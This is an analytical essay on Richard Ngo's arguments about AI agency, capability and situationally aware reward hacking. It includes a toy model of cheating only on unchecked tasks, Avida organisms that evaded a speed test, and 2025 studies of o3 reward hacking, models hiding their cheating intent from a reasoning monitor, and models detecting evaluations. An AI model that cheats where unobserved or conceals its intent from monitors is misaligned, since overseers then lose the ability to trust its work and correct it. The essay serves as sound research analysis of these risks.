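Ngo told AXRP that he accepted much of this. He said that a capable system has to set itself subgoals, and that as this ability grows, it becomes increasingly unnatural for the system to make an exception for humans. He doubted that the abilities are so tightly connected in systems only somewhat better than people.

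Human evolution can't settle the disagreement over whether the ability to understand can be separated from the ability to act. Natural selection favoured understanding only insofar as it led to useful action, so humans would have both abilities either way, and there is no lineage of pure question-answerers to compare us with.

### Open environments, rivals and altruism

Ngo also uses evolution to argue the other side. He writes that humans developed general intelligence because they needed to interact with an open-ended environment to achieve their goals. Developers might imitate this by training an agent in a complex simulated world or through long conversations. Agents that thought about the distant effects of their actions would generally do better in such training, so it would push them towards agency even if the developers wanted only intelligence. Competition would add to this pressure,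 because agents would have to adapt when rivals interfered with their plans and would benefit from looking further ahead than those rivals.

Ngo remarks that interaction between many agents also led humans to develop altruism, some of it not consequentialist, and he takes this as a sign of how hard such effects are to predict. For example, a person who hands in a lost wallet without asking what good it will do is following a rule, which makes them less like an agent that chooses every action by its outcome.

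Ngo makes this remark in passing and does not forecast altruistic AIs. Counting on them would be risky, because humans have often been altruistic only toward their own group. AIs that trained together might likewise be generous to each other but indifferent to humans.

If several training methods could produce AGI, Ngo expected economic pressure to favour the ones that made the most agentic systems, since those would be the most useful.

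### Language models that learned to act

The prediction about economic pressure has held up well. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write and run programs, use other software, check the results and try something else when a step fails. They selected for planning and flexibility, and the models have developed both to a considerable degree. But this can't confirm that agency won't arise without selection, because developers did select for these traits. A model trained only to predict text would be a better test.

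Ngo soon became less sure about such models. In his August 2022 report, he says GPT-3 might already pursue goals of a sort. He notes that the line between supervised and reinforcement learning can be very blurry, and doubts that avoiding reinforcement learning would do much for alignment beyond slowing progress. In the conference paper, Ngo and colleagues say there is already evidence that goals can arise in networks trained only on prediction. They cite a survey by Jacob Andreas, whose findings suggest that language models infer and use representations of intentions, beliefs and goals.

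These representations probably come from people. Natural selection made humans into agents, humans wrote about their plans, and a network predicts their writing better if it can model the planning. The network can therefore learn to model planning without being selected for agency itself. Models may pick up some bad behaviour in the same way, as in the tests where Claude seemed to act like an AI in a dramatic story. A weaker version of Ngo's claim is probably still true, namely that predicting text gives a model many of the components of agency, and reinforcement learning teaches it to use them reliably over a long task.

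Self-awareness fits the original claim less well. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that an AI would be very unlikely to acquire a model of itself without significant pressure to do so, even though basically every organism has one. GPT-4, which had never had to keep a body alive, still did well when Ngo and colleagues tested its situational awareness. But OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be an assistant, and an assistant does its job better if it knows what it is.

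### Brain size and the limits of intelligence

Ngo also uses evolution to estimate how capable AI might become. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, yet humans are vastly more intelligent. Neural networks regularly grow by a factor of three. In the August 2022 report, Ngo concludes that developers will probably build vastly superhuman systems soon after human-level ones. Ngo and colleagues later moved the comparison to an endnote, as one of several reasons to expect that significantly superhuman AI is possible.

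Brain size may not explain all of the gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. In 2021, Ngo listed two other differences. Humans have small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry, that make them much better at learning from others, and they grow up in a rich culture. A person who grew up alone would have a full-sized brain, but would probably not outthink a chimpanzee by nearly as much as other people do.

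Neural networks have also tripled in size many times, but no single tripling has opened a gap comparable to the one between chimpanzees and humans. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, or over four triplings. It was much better than GPT-2, but hardly by four times that gap.

A stronger argument is that evolution worked under constraints that developers do not face. In his 2020 essay on superintelligence, Ngo points out that transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and that a network could be several orders of magnitude larger than a brain. Natural selection has also had little time to improve the skills most useful today, such as mathematical reasoning, so he expects easy gains there. Ngo and colleagues make the same point more generally: evolution optimized humans for their ancestral environments, not for a wider range of intellectual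 tasks. They add that people have severely limited working memories and can't directly change how information enters and leaves their brains.

Ngo also suggests that an AI might learn general skills on tasks with plenty of data and then apply them to jobs with very little. Evolution and childhood trained people mostly on tasks unlike the ones they do at work, yet some people become good chief executives with little further training. One objection is that general intelligence may have needed something found only in the ancestral environment, such as a social arms race. Ngo answers that developers could recreate most such conditions in training.

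The arguments about capability rely on evolution much less than the arguments about goals do. The reasoning is that if the human brain can do what it does under tight limits, a physical system with looser limits could do more. This does not require gradient descent to resemble natural selection. It also does not show what a superhuman AI would want, since greater speed and memory would be as useful for carrying out instructions as for seizing power. Within the second species argument, it supports only the premise that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, which Ngo already found the most convincing.

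## Reward hacking that depends on knowing when one is watched

Ngo and his co-authors also cite evolution when they argue that an AI may learn to misbehave only where its supervisors will not notice. They support this claim with digitally evolved organisms that changed their behaviour during tests, rather than with a comparison to humans. The claim combines reward hacking with situational awareness, and the example supports the first much better than the second.

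### Reward hacking and situational awareness

Training on human judgments does not eliminate reward hacking. Ngo and colleagues note that some language models trained this way have produced text that scored very highly under the learned reward function but poorly with human raters.

Reward hacking does not require any understanding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs, and many of them describe such cases. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests counted as being in order.

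Ngo and colleagues treat situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances, as a matter of degree. In a policy with a lot of it, this knowledge would include how people are likely to respond to the policy's behaviour, the fact that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, and how developers might use copies of it later. The term does not imply consciousness, and researchers can test for situational awareness by observing a model's behaviour.

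Ngo and colleagues expect training to produce situational awareness because it is useful on ordinary tasks. A model that understands its own knowledge and abilities can report how confident it is in an answer and choose plans it can carry out. But the same skill would help the model reason about flaws in how people reward it, and exploit them only where it expects nobody to notice.

One of the paper's examples of situationally aware reward hacking is a policy that agrees with its supervisor's stated views whether or not they are true. Language models trained on human feedback already tend to do this. Ngo and colleagues also asked GPT-3 how it should answer a question about the first Moon landing if a conspiracy theorist were scoring the answer, and it chose the answer that people never landed on the Moon. They do not claim that GPT-3 was situationally aware, since its answers usually became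 incoherent under detailed questioning.

### Why penalties can favour subtler misbehaviour

Ngo and colleagues expect penalising reward hacking to work at first, while the hacking is crude. Later, supervisors will see less of it but will find it hard to tell whether the policy has improved or has learned which kinds of misbehaviour go unnoticed. This gets harder as models produce work that is difficult to check, such as long documents and complicated code.

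A simple invented model shows how this could happen. Suppose supervisors check a share *q* of tasks closely. Cutting a corner earns extra reward *g* if nobody notices and costs *k* if somebody does. Compared with a policy that never cuts corners, the alternatives score as follows:

- A policy that always cuts corners gains (1 − *q*)*g* − *qk*.
- A policy that cuts corners only on unchecked tasks gains (1 − *q*)*g*.

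The second amount does not depend on *k*, so it stays positive however severe the penalty is. A severe enough penalty makes indiscriminate cheating worse than honesty, but selective cheating remains slightly better than honesty.

Real policies would sometimes misjudge whether anyone was checking. If a policy that tries to cheat only on unchecked tasks misjudges a share *e* of both checked and unchecked tasks, its average gain per task becomes (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)*g* − *qek*. If supervisors check 90% of tasks, *g* is 1 and the penalty *k* is 20, this gain is positive only when the policy misjudges fewer than 1 task in 181. If the supervisors raise the penalty to 200, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,801. Penalties therefore do deter a policy that is bad at telling when it is being checked.

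However, if a policy still cheats, larger penalties also increase its reward for getting better at telling when it is being watched. In the same example, reducing its error rate by one percentage point is worth about 0.18 with the smaller penalty and 1.8 with the larger one. In this sense, penalising misbehaviour can reward subtler misbehaviour.

The effect may not arise if penalties eliminate cheating before a policy can distinguish the two kinds of task, because the policy may then never try selective cheating and be rewarded for it. Supervisors can also reduce *g* by correcting the flaw in the reward, which removes the incentive to cheat whether or not anyone is checking. The paper's warning applies most strongly when a model already knows a lot about its supervision and the supervisors cannot find the flaw.

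### How this differs from deceptive alignment

Suppose developers train a coding model on many tasks. Experts read the code for some tasks, and only automated tests check the rest. The model learns to write sound code when the request mentions a review, and otherwise to write whatever passes the tests. All of this misbehaviour happens during training and earns reward.

A list of what this model does on each kind of training task would describe it completely. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues say that such a model needs only to detect that different behaviours earn reward in different parts of its training. It does not necessarily have to plan or have broadly scoped goals.

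A deceptively aligned model, by contrast, would write sound code on every training task and wait until deployment to pursue its own goal, which must therefore extend beyond training.

The selective cheat is therefore an easier problem in one respect, because it leaves bad code in the training records, where more careful reviewers could find it and correct the rewards. Even perfect reviewers would find nothing to correct in a deceptively aligned model's records. The selective cheat can still do harm after deployment without planning to, because a customer who cannot read code may get the kind of work the model learned to do when nobody was reviewing its code.

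Ngo and colleagues present their example from digital evolution in the discussion of selective reward hacking, before they turn to deceptive alignment. It belongs there because the programs had no plans for the future.

### The programs that played dead

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, ran the experiment in Avida, a software system for digital evolution. Avida runs an organism's code faster if the organism performs certain tasks on the numbers it receives, which lets it copy itself faster. Nobody gives the organisms a target, and the ones that copy themselves fastest take over.

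Lehman and colleagues recount that Ofria wanted to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations. Faster copying was a nuisance for this purpose, because he could not easily separate its benefits from those of robustness. He therefore tried to stop the organisms from getting any faster:

1. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused.
2. It put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
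3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. Otherwise the mutant went back into the population.

The copying rate stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, then started to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so the system returned them to the population, where they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

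Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but the copying rate kept rising because some organisms performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. Since the system tested organisms only when they mutated, one that passed by chance could presumably produce a line of exact copies that were never tested.

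In the end, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors, so behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped.

### Which paper reports the episode

The conference paper cites a 2001 article by Claus Wilke, Ofria and others as the source for the organisms, and also cites Lehman and colleagues. The 2001 article is titled "Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest", which does not suggest that it describes organisms cheating on tests.

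*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) re-examines that experiment and describes its design. Wilke and his co-authors took pairs of organisms with a common ancestor, let one adapt to a high mutation rate and the other to a low one, and then made the two compete at various mutation rates. At high rates, the organism that copied itself more slowly won, because mutations did less damage to its descendants. Biologists picture such an organism on a low, flat hill, where a step in any direction changes little, and its rival on a steep peak.

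That experiment depended on letting organisms adapt, while Ofria was trying to keep them from getting faster. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2001 article only for the general line of research. The episode therefore seems to come from related work by Ofria, and the collection by Lehman and colleagues is the right source for it.

An earlier account appeared in a Discover cover story (2005), which quotes Ofria on the same events and says they happened "not long ago". This also suggests a date later than the 2001 experiment. In the magazine's account, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they received the test inputs, while in the later collection they stopped copying themselves. Neither account gives the number of runs, the size of the increase or the code that produced the behaviour.

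These gaps make the example weaker evidence than a published experiment. There is still little reason to doubt the main events, since Ofria co-authored the collection and its editors describe it as fact-checked. The editors chose the stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen.

### Selection without understanding

The result can be explained without treating the organisms as cunning, although Ofria himself described them that way when he told *Discover* that they had said "let's play dead". A mutant survived the test if it copied itself no faster than its parent there, and it left more descendants if it copied itself faster everywhere else, so any mutation that produced both effects would spread. The organisms "recognised" the test only in the sense that certain numbers caused them to run different instructions.

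This is good evidence that selection can favour behaviour that depends on a test, but it does not show that the organisms reasoned about the test. The main text of the conference paper describes policies that reason about flaws in their feedback and predict what supervisors will miss. The organisms fit the weaker version in the paper's endnote, in which a policy only has to detect that different behaviours earn reward in different places. Ngo and colleagues call the example a "precursor", which is fair if the word refers to the pressure towards such behaviour, but misleading if it suggests that the organisms had a simple form of situational awareness.

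The difference matters when supervisors introduce a new check. The organisms could get past Ofria's second test only after new mutations had arisen and spread, and many organisms presumably died in the process. A model that understood what a check was for might adjust to a new one on first encountering it. Ngo argues in his August 2022 report that finding a clever way to solve a hard task takes the same core skills as finding a clever way to make people believe it has been solved, though Avida provides no evidence for or against this.

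The organisms were also under selection the whole time, including in the normal environment, where it favored faster copying. The counterpart in AI is a set of training tasks that supervisors check with varying care. The experiment does not show that a system would behave well throughout training and then change afterward, since no similar selection pressure would favor the change.

Gradient descent may also find such behaviour more or less easily than mutation does. According to *Discover*, Avida ran billions of organisms on a cluster of 200 computers, and each could make tens of thousands of copies within minutes, so even a very unlikely mutation had many chances to occur. A language model in training produces far fewer attempts, but it does not have to discover by accident that tests exist, because its training data describes them. In terms of the invented model above, it may start with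 a fairly low error rate.

Ofria's final solution gives developers some encouragement, but it depended on his being able to measure exactly how fast every organism copied itself, at every moment, in the environment that mattered. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model's legal advice is honest.

### The oscillator that used a radio signal

The conference paper's other example of digital evolution, the oscillator that used radio signals from nearby computers, comes from a 2002 article by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. An oscillator is a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal.

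In an endnote about why goals might become broadly scoped, Ngo and colleagues cite Bird and Layzell's circuit to show that a system may come to depend on information from channels its designers did not intend. The circuit is poor evidence about the scope of goals, because it had no goal and nothing about it grew in scale. It is more useful for thinking about selective misbehaviour, which requires a policy to have some cue for when misbehaving is safe. Developers might try to remove every such cue from their tests, but the circuit suggests that they could easily miss one.

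Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature and on the chip Thompson had used. When he disabled some elements that had no connection to the main circuit, its performance got worse. The circuit apparently relied on a subtle electromagnetic effect between components.

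An example with simulated animals more closely resembles a test. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which foods were poisonous, but they happened to present food and poison in strict alternation. The networks that evolved ignored what was in front of them and alternated between eating and not eating, which scored very well until the researchers randomised the order.

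None of these systems behaved differently because someone was checking. As with Ofria's organisms, selection used a regularity that the experimenters had not noticed. The oscillator therefore supports the claim that cues are hard to remove, but neither it nor the organisms support the claim that a policy will understand what the cues mean.

### The example it replaced

In August 2022, Ngo suggested that a policy might follow instructions most of the time but disobey when this was hard to notice and earned more reward. In a footnote, he cited high-functioning psychopaths who blend into wider society as evidence that this strategy is not too hard to learn. He did not mention digital organisms in connection with this kind of behaviour.

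Unlike the organisms, a man who feels no concern for others but understands what they expect can choose when to be charming and can adapt to people he has never met. The comparison is much less informative about training. He may have learned to hide his cruelty because adults punished him when they saw it, which would fit the paper's warning about penalties. But he may just as well have lacked concern for others from the start and learned good manners as everyone else does. His existence doesn't show that rewarding an initially indifferent system for good behaviour tends to make it like him.

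The conference paper uses more ordinary human examples in its discussion of deceptive alignment. Some employees work much harder when their manager is present, and some politicians behave much better in public than in private. These comparisons are easier to accept because they don't require an unusual type of person. They also have little to do with evolution, since people can learn from experience when their manager is likely to come in.

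### What GPT-4 knew about itself in 2023

Ngo and colleagues looked for situational awareness in language models. GPT-4 scored 85% on questions from Ethan Perez and others, whose own results with those questions had been inconclusive.

The questions offered two answers each, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A model that knew 70% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 85%. Some questions were also easy. One asked whether Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, or Frank Sinatra had been more relevant to the model's development. To answer, GPT-4 had to know that it was a neural network and know something about the history of the field, but it did not have to use that knowledge for any purpose of its own.

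GPT-4 scored perfectly at judging which news articles could have been in its pretraining data, but the test used only ten articles. When Ngo and colleagues removed all information about dates, the model made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers. It could still often infer the period from events in an article, such as the job someone held.

Another result from 2023 came closer to showing a model acting on such knowledge. Lukas Berglund and others found that some language models changed their outputs to match AI systems described in their training data, even though the descriptions contained no sample outputs. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples used prompts that encouraged a model to think about itself, but they are mainly concerned with models that would do this reliably without such prompts.

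### Reward hacking in later models

By 2025, reward hacking had become a practical problem in the most capable models. That June, METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In a larger collection of mostly software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1%). METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

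Like GenProg, o3 sometimes got a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, but only o3 could say that this was wrong. When METR asked it ten times whether one such solution matched what the user wanted, it said no every time. This shows a kind of understanding that no digital organism has. But o3 generally cheated where its testers could see it, so these results are not evidence of cheating that depends on who is watching.

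Developers have had some success in reducing the problem. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which reports the models' test results, Claude Opus 4 on average wrote code that merely satisfied the tests 67% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 69% less often. The simplest explanation is that the training worked, but Ngo and colleagues say supervisors will find results like this hard to interpret once models understand how people check them.

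Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI came closer to testing the claim about penalties in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, and used a second model to look for reward hacking. The second model caught 95% of one type of hack when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. A light penalty helped somewhat, but under a heavier one the model stopped mentioning the intention and continued to cheat at a high rate.

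This is strong evidence that penalties can remove the signs of misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour. It does not show that the model understood it was hiding anything. Training penalised a certain kind of reasoning but kept rewarding the hacks, so it could have removed the reasoning and kept the hacks as blindly as selection removed fast copying during tests and kept it elsewhere.

### Models that can tell when someone is testing them

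In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and others measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation.

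In the invented example earlier in this section, a model that cheated selectively had to be right more than 99% of the time, so a score of 0.83 would fall well short. But the example assumed that supervisors check most tasks and punish cheating severely. A model could also cheat only when it was most confident.

Models have also remarked, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model's behaviour got somewhat worse in some cases. This result is more informative than the remarks because it suggests that the suspicion affected what the model did.

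OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained o3 to follow principles against covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding information. Its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

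Unlike the digital organisms, these models represent the idea of a test, and their behaviour partly depends on it. But the findings don't establish that training rewarded the models for misbehaving where nobody would notice. A model may instead behave better in a test because its training data associates tests with careful behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow a model through training and see whether undetected cheating earned reward, and whether the cheating then became concentrated in the tasks with the weakest checks.
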